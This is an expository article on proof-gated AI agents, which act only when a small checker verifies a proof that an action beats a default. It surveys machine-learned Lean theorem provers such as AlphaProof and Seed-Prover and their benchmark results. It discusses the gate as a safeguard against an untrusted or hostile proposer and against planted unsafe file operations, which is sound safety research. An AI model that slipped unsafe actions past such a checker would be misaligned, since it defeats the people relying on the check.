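# Machine-learned theorem provers and the gap between good actions and provably good actions

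## Agents that act only on proof, and the good actions they miss

A proof-gated agent is an artificial agent that leaves its default behaviour only when it receives a checked proof that the alternative is at least as good. A powerful component that nobody has to trust suggests an action and supplies the proof, and a small program that people can read and test checks it. The design is attractive because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so the agent's safety can rest on a modest amount of simple code.

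An agent that acts only on proof passes up every good action that it cannot prove is good. How much it loses this way depends partly on how good machines are at finding proofs. Machine-learned theorem provers, which are neural networks that write proofs for a computer to check, have become much stronger since 2024. Their results give the first real evidence of how much of the loss a strong component for suggesting proofs removes. Their results also show how much of the loss comes from writing the formal statement, from checking, or from the limits of the proof system itself.

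### The proposer, the checker and the fallback

In 2014 Fallenstein and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formalised the design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent makes one observation o and then takes one action a, each from a finite set. An action can be a command to a robot arm, but it also includes the internal state in which the agent leaves itself, so rewriting its own code counts as an action. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking a after observing o, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never has to compute its values. That definition contains nearly everything the agent assumes about its environment.

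A fallback policy names a default action, fb(o), for each observation. "Do nothing" will often serve. The proposer (Fallenstein and Soares call it the suggester) returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof of this sentence, the target theorem:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o))

The proof must be in a fixed theory T, a system of axioms and rules of inference such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The verifier then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If it is invalid, or if no proof arrives, the agent takes the fallback action.

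The argument for the design takes three lines:

1. If the checker accepts no proof, the agent takes the fallback action and does exactly as well as the fallback.
2. If the checker accepts a proof, then T proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)); and if T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true, the inequality is true.
3. One of these cases always holds, so the agent's expected utility never falls below that of its fallback.

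The argument holds whatever the proposer does. A useless proposer leaves the agent with its fallback, and a hostile one can at worst steer it to another action that is provably no worse than the fallback. But the argument guarantees only this minimum. A proposer able to prove the merits of an excellent action may offer a mediocre one instead, and the checker will accept it. Fallenstein and Soares borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The checker ensures that the agent is almost certainly not destructive, but whether it is probably beneficial depends on the proposer.

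The argument also assumes that T is sound, which the designers believe but the agent cannot prove inside T. This becomes a serious difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, when the agent is considering building a successor that trusts the same theory.

The idea is older. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites any part of its own code, including the proof search, as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. In a relaxed version, a proof that the utility is at least as high is enough. Schmidhuber noticed that the program only has to prove a comparison, which can be easy even when calculating the utilities themselves is hopeless. This helps every design of this kind. For example, it may be simple to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than making the change takes, even if nobody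 can calculate the machine's expected utility with or without the change.

Working versions now exist for narrow purposes. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that language models have made the design practical, because they can write both a modification and its proof, and only the checker has to be trusted. Amin's example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that those programs can modify as they run. Every modification must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, roughly that it adds new behaviour and leaves the old behaviour alone. The checker accepted a change under which a number placed in front of other numbers multiplies them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would double every numeric result, because no proof of conservative extension exists for it. This rejection did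 no harm, since the change did break the rule. But the rule is much easier to state than a target theorem about utility, and proving that a change satisfies it doesn't show whether anyone should want numbers to multiply in this way.

### Three sets of actions

Fix an observation, and call an action good if its real expected utility is at least that of the fallback. Let G be the set of good actions. Let P be the set of actions for which T proves the target theorem, by a proof of any length whatever. Let F be the set of actions for which this particular proposer finds a proof within a budget B of time, memory and money. If T is sound and the formal EU agrees with the real one, the sets are nested:

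F ⊆ P ⊆ G

The provability gap is the set of actions in G but not in F. A better proposer can enlarge only F. P depends on the axioms of T and the formal statement of EU, and G depends on the world. Stronger axioms or a better formal statement can enlarge P, but people then have to trust them. If the formal statement of EU is wrong, the sets may no longer be nested, because P may contain actions that are not good.

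Schmidhuber noted that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, for instance because its axioms are too weak. A realistic one also misses improvements it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and space. This did not trouble him because he thought that humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. That seems too quick, since humans mostly act on evidence well short of proof and often do well. The fair comparison is with an agent that also acts on such evidence.

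The same gap appears when an agent relies on a statistical test instead of a proof. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, feedback and a plan of work. These agents adopt a rewrite only if it passes a validation test. If each attempt yields a qualifying rewrite with probability p, the chance of adopting one after N independent attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 64% for p = 0.05 and N = 20. Better proposals or more of them raise this bound, but the test also limits how far the agent can improve. It allows for the largest permitted loss on old tasks, whether or not that loss occurs, and adds a margin for measurement error. Once the remaining room for improvement is smaller than the two combined, no proposal can pass, however good it is.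 Cai and colleagues get past this limit by basing the test on each candidate's actual loss.

### Where a good action drops out

First, there may be no faithful statement, meaning a formal statement that expresses what its author meant. In their slides *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) write, "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear". (A specification is a formal statement of what a program or action has to do.) If EU leaves out what makes an action valuable, the target theorem for that action may be false, and a prover that fails to prove it is working correctly.

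Omissions in the written conditions can also let bad actions through. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a gate in which a language model proposes file operations and Lean, a proof-checking system, verifies stated conditions before and after each one. The gate blocked 67% of the unsafe actions planted in the experiment, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. Koomullil traced the gate's failures to clauses missing from the conditions. He says his proofs show that an output meets a stated specification, not that it is right about the world, which would require a formal description of the world.

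The target theorem may also be true but unprovable in T. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. A natural example is the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a claim about colourings of sets of numbers. It has no proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, although slightly stronger theories prove it.

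This may not often matter to an agent making everyday choices. Schmidhuber grants that there are environments in which a Gödel machine never proves a target theorem. He also considers Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. This might suggest that only trivial improvements are provable. He replies that such results concern infinite domains, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

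A finite problem can still have an absurdly long shortest proof, so the reply is good only up to a point. The classic example, again from Gödel, is a sentence whose meaning is that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols. Peano arithmetic can prove this sentence by checking that no shorter string is a proof of it. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof of the sentence below that length, though a stronger theory can have a short one. The length of the shortest proof therefore depends on the axioms as well as the theorem, and if it exceeds the budget, even a perfect search finds nothing.

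An agent also misses good actions when a proof fits within its budget but the proposer fails to find it. The naive method is to try every proof. Schmidhuber describes AIXI(t,l), a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, which examines every proof up to a length L before its first action. The computation this requires grows as L · 2^L, and 2^L already exceeds 10^30 when L is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text. Learned search replaces this enumeration with trained guesses about which steps are promising, and the new provers address this source of missed actions more directly than any other.

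Finally, the checker can make the agent miss a good action even when every other part of the system works correctly. A bug may make it reject a valid proof, or it may run out of memory on a very long one. Accepting an invalid proof does a different kind of damage, because the agent then loses its guarantee.

### One good provable action is enough

Suppose the fallback is worth 0.50 and four better actions are available. One of them is worth 0.90, but its formal EU omits most of that value and is only 0.40, so the action's target theorem is false.

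| Real worth of the action | Its target theorem | Weak proposer | Strong proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | has a short proof in T | proves it | proves it |
| 0.70 | has a very long proof in T | fails | proves it |
| 0.80 | is true, but has no proof in T | fails | fails |
| 0.90 | is false, because the formal EU omits most of the value | fails | fails |
| **What the agent obtains** | | **0.55** | **0.70** |

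An agent that always uses its fallback does 0.40 worse than the best available action. The shortfall is 0.35 with the weak proposer and 0.20 with the strong one, and even an infinitely good prover would not reduce it further. Stronger axioms that settled the case of the 0.80 action would recover half of the remaining 0.20. Correcting EU could recover all of it, if the prover could find a proof of the corrected theorem for the 0.90 action.

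The weak proposer proves one target theorem in four and the strong one two in four, but these shares are a poor guide to the utility lost. Exchange the worths, so that the action with the short proof is the one worth 0.90. The weak proposer still proves one in four, and the agent now loses nothing. Or give a prover the first three rows of the table, a success rate of 75%: the agent still ends 0.10 short. The agent takes a single action, so if the proposer offers the best action it can prove, what matters is

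utility lost = (highest worth in G) − (highest worth in F, or the fallback's worth if F is empty).

A benchmark scores a prover on a fixed set of statements, but a proposer can choose which action to argue for. If the 0.70 action needs a very long proof, a simpler variant worth 0.68 may have a short one. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to optimize its route in every detail, but it should be easy to prove that setting off now is better than going hungry. He observes that limited changes are often easier to justify than total ones. Where such variants are plentiful, the proposer could miss many good actions and still lose little utility. The loss would stay large wherever most of the value lies in actions whose worth depends on facts that nobody has formalized.

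### Evidence in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes to a self-improving AI system do more good than harm. Their own system rewrites its code without such proof and tests each new version on programming tasks. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. An agent that started from the same code but made only changes it could prove good would have stayed at 20.0% on SWE-bench if it could prove none of them.

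A coding agent would probably benefit from an extra tool for running tests, but this depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. Even a stronger prover could not prove the benefit without a premise about how the model behaves when it has the tool. Testing has problems too. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

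In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a statistical gate that adopts a change only when fresh data favour it so strongly that the chance of ever adopting a non-improvement stays below a chosen limit. In one experiment, repeated 2,000 times, the system adjusted the setting of a numerical integration method over 40 rounds. Rejecting every proposal, and so always keeping the fallback, ended with 47% of the tasks solved. The statistical gate reached 78% and never adopted a non-improvement. A quick screening test reached 76%, but in 76.5% of the runs it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. The statistical gate needed about nine times as many comparisons as the screening test.

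This was a small problem, and anyone with the full table of results could have picked the best setting at once. Still, the thirty points directly measure how much an agent can lose by never leaving the fallback. Wu and colleagues separately calculated the effect of making the test stricter. For a change with a real gain of 0.10, cutting the permitted error rate from 5% to about 0.05% reduced the chance of acceptance from 29% to 5%.

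Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real-world agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, as they say in the abstract of their later paper "Vingean Reflection", given in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They study such agents because they see no better formal model of the abstract reasoning an agent needs when it cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do. In the 2014 paper, they also say that reasoning about the environment through formal logic is "not a realistic assumption". They add that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that they expect self-improving systems to use it wherever they need very high confidence in a property of that code. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a MIRI researcher wrote that the systems he had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than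 humans do. An agent that acts only on proof is thus best treated as a limiting case. If engineers ever do require proof, it will probably be for a few grave decisions, such as changes to an agent's own code.

### Lean and the vocabulary of machine-checked proof

Most of the learned provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term, meaning an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the claimed type, which *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains is a mechanical task. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does this check, takes a term and a type and either certifies that they match or rejects them. In a proof-gated agent that used Lean, the kernel would be the checker, and Lean's logic with its axioms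 would be the theory T.

Many existing proofs depend on which axioms are allowed. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) traced the dependencies of 471,260 entries in Lean's main library and found that 171,522 of them, about 36%, rely on the axiom of choice. The count covers only the proofs in the library, and some of those theorems may well have other proofs that avoid the axiom.

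People and models usually write tactics rather than proof terms. Tactics are commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. *Construction-Verification* (2026) lists some common ones, including "rw", which rewrites an expression using an equation, and "linarith", which proves linear inequalities. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a one-line proof in which the hypothesis h is a = b and the goal is b = a. The tactic "exact h.symm" reverses the equation and closes the goal. Lean expands the tactic into a proof term, which the kernel checks.

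Mathlib, the main library, supplies definitions and theorems that a new proof can cite instead of deriving them again. In September 2026 it held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). Citing them keeps proofs short, which can bring a theorem back within an agent's budget. However, the library covers mathematics, so people would still have to write the part of a target theorem that describes the agent's surroundings.

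Researchers usually report a prover's success as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. *NanoProof* (2026), for instance, reports 50.8% pass@16 on the test portion of MiniF2F, a collection of formalized problems, mostly from competitions. Pass@k is the fair measure for a proof-gated agent because the kernel rejects failed attempts, which use only computing time, and k becomes part of the budget B. In many other uses of AI, pass@k would overstate the system's ability, since somebody would have to pick the right answer out of the k attempts.

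## Learned search, one proof step at a time: AlphaProof

The Gödel machine finds its proofs by systematic search. AIXI(t,l) enumerates every proof. To avoid this, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005) proposes searching through short programs that write proofs. Each program w gets a share P(w) of the running time, and in a language with K instructions this share shrinks by a factor of K with every instruction in w. If w would write the required proof in f steps, the search takes roughly f / P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, because 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the problem.

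That constant makes exhaustive search useless in practice. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has 100 possible tactics, there are 100^20 = 10^40 sequences. A computer trying a billion a second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to try them all. A theorem usually has more than one proof, but this hardly helps unless it has an astronomical number of them. Schmidhuber writes that the constant slowdowns in AIXI(t,l) and a related design typically far exceed 10^1000.

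Suppose a trained model proposes the tactics and picks the right one with probability 0.5 at each step. A complete attempt at the 20-step proof succeeds with probability 0.5^20, so the search needs about a million attempts on average. In Schmidhuber's terms, training has moved most of the running time towards plausible proofs. But the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and at the same accuracy a 60-step proof needs about 10^18. Restarting from the beginning after each failure is also wasteful. A searcher that could tell after every tactic whether it had helped would need about two tries per step, or 40 for the 20-step proof. A good prover therefore needs to judge its progress as well as guess the next step.

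### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof is a theorem prover that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, November 2025) describes the method. The system writes Lean proofs one tactic at a time. At each step, it takes the proof state, a text that lists the available hypotheses and open goals, and outputs a tactic, also as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new proof state.

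One tactic in the paper is "let p := minFac (n! + 1)", which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This is the inventive step in a standard proof that some prime is larger than n. No fixed list of 100 tactics would contain it, so the prover actually has many more choices than in the example above.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the proof state and produces two outputs. The first is a policy, a probability distribution over tactics, from which the search samples six at a time. The second is a value, an estimate of how many tactics the proof still needs. The search combines them in a tree whose nodes are proof states. In each simulation, it walks from the original theorem down to a state it has not yet explored and samples tactics there. It discards those that Lean rejects, merges those that lead to the same state, and passes the new value estimate back up the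 path. On the way down, it chooses at each state s the tactic a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Here N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried a at s, N(s) is the total for all tactics at s, π is the policy's probability, and c(s) sets how much the search explores. Q is 0.99^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of tactics left, so Q is 1 when d = 1 and about 0.83 when d = 20. The rest of the formula favours tactics the search has rarely tried.

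In the paper's supplement, Hubert and colleagues give τ as 200, which almost erases the policy's preferences. A tactic with probability 0.5 gets only about 3% more weight in the second term than one with probability 0.001. The policy therefore matters mainly for choosing which tactics enter the tree, and after that the value estimates mostly guide the search. With the same settings, a state receives a second batch of six tactics only after about 2,150 visits. If the first batch lacks the necessary tactic, the search may exhaust its budget before the second arrives.

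Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. In an example from *NanoProof*, the goal is to show that n · m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, and considering separately whether each number is zero leaves four goals. AlphaProof treats such goals as separate problems, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In the arithmetic above, two independent goals of ten steps each need about 2,000 attempts, while one chain of 20 steps needs a million. At a split, the search favours the unproved goal that looks hardest, since proving the easy ones doesn't help if the hard one fails. The split's value is the value of its longest branch, which rewards the network for dividing a problem evenly.

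Some splits produce goals that depend on each other. For example, one can prove 2 ≤ 5 by finding a number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, but a choice of m that makes one goal true may make the other false. *NanoProof* keeps such goals together.

### Learning from proofs and disproofs

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words or symbols) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib. Most of its skill came from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof tried to prove statements and learned from its successes.

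This stage required far more formal statements than people had written. A specially trained version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were unfaithful, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because each was a definite mathematical claim.

For each attempt, a scheduling program selected a statement and, at random, whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. If AlphaProof had only tried to prove statements, the false ones would have used computing time without teaching the network anything. The scheduler dropped statements once AlphaProof had disproved them, gave priority to new statements and to those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and raised the search budget after failures, from 250 simulations up to a limit of 16,000. The network trained only on successful proofs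 and disproofs and on human proof steps from Mathlib, which made up 10% of the mix.

The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day's work by one of Google's AI chips), and producing the formal statements took another 100,000. Together this is nearly 500 years of work for a single chip, but this work is done only once and the network can be reused for later theorems. The finished network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with vastly more search, which is good evidence that training did more than speed up a search that would have succeeded anyway.

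### Training on the problem at hand

If ordinary search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the theorem it has to prove. Gemini writes variants of the theorem, including simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network repeats the reinforcement learning cycle on the variants and the original theorem, and stops when it proves the original.

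A proof-gated agent could use this method without weakening its guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the proposer. But it would need a lot of compute, because it would have to repeat the extra training for each new hard theorem. Hubert and colleagues used budgets of 50 and 500 TPU-days per problem. One training run can cover several theorems, although each adds its own variants.

### The 2024 Olympiad

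The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. DeepMind froze the system's main training and settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof solved problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and problem 2, in number theory. Each took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Only five contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the formal statement, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave every solution full marks, for a total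 of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

The students had nine hours for the whole exam. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion that AlphaProof co-developer Eric Wieser started on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems with three days for each. Elapsed time also understates how much computation AlphaProof used, since many chips can work at once.

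The hand-written statements were another advantage. The judges accepted them because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems. But formalizing the problems was sometimes hard, and the experts could not formalize problem 5 at all on the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof proved. Three problems are too few to establish a pattern, but the actions an agent has trouble describing formally may also be those it has trouble proving good.

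Three of the algebra and number theory problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, as did problem 5. Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. A proposer with a long list of candidate actions could also use disproofs to avoid wasting effort on false target theorems, though the result for problem 6 suggests that this would not work reliably.

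Some of the proofs are very strange. The Lean expert Floris van Doorn pointed out in the forum discussion that the solution to problem 2 starts with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. It carries out the entire argument in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. This is harmless for a proof-gated agent, because the kernel checks only validity, but it makes the proof much less useful to a person who wants to know why an action is good.

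### What more computing buys

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on three collections that people had formalized: a corrected version of MiniF2F, 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The table below shows the share it solved, with search alone in the first two rows and with added training on variants in the last two.

| Average computing per problem | MiniF2F test | Past IMO problems | IMO combinatorics only | Putnam |
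|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

These were exceptional results for their time. The strongest rival in the paper's comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems.

Computing per problem rises 360,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom. The extra computing narrows the provability gap, but each tenfold increase raises success on the IMO problems by only about 4.5 percentage points, and this rate is similar throughout the range. The gain also depends heavily on the subject, and in combinatorics it is only about 1.6 points. If the overall rate continued, which is far from certain, solving the remaining 42% of the IMO problems would take about nine more tenfold increases.

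Training on variants with the largest budget solved about 15 percentage points more of the IMO and Putnam problems than the 12-hour search. Plain search stopped at 12 TPU-hours, so some of the gain might have come from searching for longer. Hubert and colleagues report that the number and quality of the variants also affect the result. On Putnam geometry, however, success fell from 39.5% with 12 hours of search to 30.0% with 50 TPU-days, a difference of only about two of the 20 problems.

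Hubert and colleagues name several limits. Few academic groups could afford the training, and the hardest problems take days to solve. The successes are mostly in competition mathematics, which uses a fixed set of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones. Olympiad geometry was out of reach because Mathlib lacked so many of the necessary notions, such as incircles, that even stating many of the problems was impractical.

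### A small open system, and what became of AlphaProof

By October 2026 a university group could build a modest prover of this kind. *NanoProof*, by Matěj Kripner and Milan Straka of Charles University in Prague, describes one with 1 billion parameters that closely follows AlphaProof's search. They have released its data, code and trained network. Initial training took 16.3 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, and reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computing in total, or 17,000 times as much counting only its main reinforcement learning. They avoided the translation step by using about 97,000 formal statements that were already public.

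NanoProof solves 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems. On the same corrected version of the problems, AlphaProof solves 96.3% with its smallest budget, two TPU-minutes per problem. NanoProof used the equivalent of about 4.5 TPU-minutes per problem, by Kripner and Straka's conversion rates, so AlphaProof's lead seems to come from its training and larger network rather than from longer searches. Kripner and Straka say that their system is not yet good enough for IMO or Putnam problems. It beats HyperTree Proof Search, a system of the same kind from 2022, with about a ninetieth of the computing.

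Their measurements also show how a small prover wastes search effort. In one run, 32% of the states received fewer distinct tactics than intended because the network repeated itself, and 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic raised the success rate by 2.0 percentage points with a budget of 16 simulations. One proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) used 30 tactics, and an automatic pruning procedure cut it to three. NanoProof also found 12 incorrect proofs that an older interface to Lean accepted during the search, so Kripner and Straka recheck every final proof in Lean itself.

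When a forum member asked in July 2024 whether AlphaProof could already be tried on research mathematics, Buzzard said no and called the IMO "child's play" by comparison. Kim Morrison, another Lean expert, thought research uses were closer, because mathematicians would value a machine that could sometimes confirm a small lemma. Later work has supported Morrison's view. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that resolved nine of Paul Erdős's open problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The agent is called AlphaProof Nexus, and its fuller version uses AlphaProof as a specialised tool, according to the Chinese news report *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026). A basic agent, which only alternated between a general language model and feedback from Lean, solved the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

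## Models that write and repair whole proofs: the open provers

AlphaProof sends Lean one tactic at a time. In the other main method, a language model writes the complete proof at once. Lean compiles it and either accepts it or returns errors with their positions, which the model uses to write another version. The model can plan the whole argument before it commits to any step, but one mistake makes the attempt fail.

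*Aristotle* (2025), which describes a step-by-step system, reports that step-by-step and whole-proof systems had alternated in leading the benchmarks for two years. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, found that whole-proof systems dominated one of the main leaderboards in January 2026. Many of the best-known whole-proof systems of 2025 were open, meaning anyone could download the trained model.

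### The training loop

Developers train these models in a loop:

1. The model writes several proofs for each statement in a large collection.
2. Lean checks the proofs, and the developers keep the valid ones.
3. Further training makes the model more likely to write proofs like these.
4. The developers add new statements of suitable difficulty and start again.

In the simplest version, called expert iteration, the model just learns to imitate its own valid proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, began this way and then switched to reinforcement learning. In each round, their model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 statements, and a proof earned a reward of 1 if it was valid and 0 if not. The learning method compares each proof with the others for the same statement:

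advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes a proof more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one proof in 32 is valid, it gets an advantage of about 5.6, and each failure gets about −0.18. If all 32 fail or all 32 succeed, every proof gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that statement.

The choice of training statements therefore matters a great deal. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained its model only on statements that the model proved at least once but in no more than 75% of attempts. *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance, 2025) dropped any statement that its model proved more than a quarter of the time. At the other extreme, if a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving a statement, only about one in 3,000 groups of 32 attempts will contain a valid proof. The model can hardly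 learn from such a statement until something else makes it easier to prove.

### Subgoals, long reasoning, repair and lemmas

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks hard statements into subgoals, which are intermediate claims that are easier to prove. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, plans the proof in ordinary language and writes the subgoals in Lean, marking each with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove the subgoals one by one. Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of problems that the smaller model could not prove directly, but for which it could prove every subgoal. They combined the subgoal proofs into a full proof of each problem, added DeepSeek-V3's plan, and used these examples to start training the final model, which has 671 billion parameters. They also used the subgoals as new training statements.

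Kimina-Prover, which also appeared as a preview in April 2025, writes long informal reasoning before the proof. According to Ren and colleagues, its developers built the first training examples by starting with complete formal proofs and their informal counterparts, then having a general-purpose model reconstruct the reasoning in between.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can work with or without such reasoning, so its scores show how much the reasoning helps. On MiniF2F, the large model writes about 760 tokens per attempt without reasoning and about 6,750 with it, roughly nine times as many. With 32 attempts per problem, it solves 73.8% of the problems without reasoning and 82.4% with it. Without reasoning, it reaches only 78.3% even with 8,192 attempts per problem, 256 times as many.

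Goedel-Prover-V2 added self-correction and synthetic problems of graded difficulty. When a proof attempt failed, a Lean tactic extracted the goals that the attempt had left open, and these became new training statements. Some of them might be false, so Lin and colleagues also included their negations. A separate language model wrote easier versions of problems the prover had failed on and harder versions of those it had solved.

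When a proof fails, the prover uses Lean's error messages to write up to two revised proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, these revisions raised the number of Putnam problems solved from 43 to 57. With up to five revisions and room for more text, the prover solved 92.7% of MiniF2F in 32 attempts per problem, slightly more than it solved in 8,192 attempts without revision. The score fell significantly when Lin and colleagues withheld the error messages, so the benefit didn't come only from the extra tries.

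Seed-Prover writes separate lemmas before the main proof. Lean can check each lemma independently, and the system stores the proved ones in a pool for later attempts. As with AlphaProof's split goals, the attempts needed for separate lemmas add up instead of multiplying. If three lemmas each succeed one time in ten, proving them separately takes about 30 attempts, while proving all three in the same attempt would take about 1,000.

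With its largest search budget, Seed-Prover generates about 5,000 conjectures about a problem, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has thousands of facts, and it uses a few hundred of them in the final proof. The lemmas it rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones. Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, using a separate engine for geometry. In a later version, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the model can submit one lemma at a time and reuse it once Lean has accepted it. This is closer to step-by-step search, but each step is a lemma instead of a tactic.

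### The scores of 2025 and of late 2026

Developers mostly compared these systems on two benchmarks. The test half of MiniF2F has 244 problems, from routine high-school exercises to IMO problems. PutnamBench, drawn from the Putnam competition, grew from 644 problems to 672.

The last two rows of the table come from *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). The h1 system is a simple harness that lets a general-purpose model keep working on a proof with Lean's feedback until it succeeds or the money runs out. In the table, k is the number of independent attempts, and a dash marks a missing figure.

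| System | Date | Parameters | MiniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 671 billion | 82.4% (k = 32); 88.9% (k = 8,192) | 49 of 658 (k = 1,024) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 72 billion | 68.9% (k = 32); 80.7% (k = 8,192) | – |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, small version | April 2025 | 7 billion | 63.1% (k = 32); 70.8% (k = 1,024) | 10 (k = 192) |
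| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | – | nearly all | 329 (medium budget) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with self-correction | August 2025 | 32 billion | 90.4% (k = 32); 92.6% (k = 1,024) | 86 (k = 184) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | – | – | 581 of 672 (10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem) |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | October 2026 | – | – | 598 of 672 (one long attempt) |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | – | – | 670 of 672 (one long attempt) |

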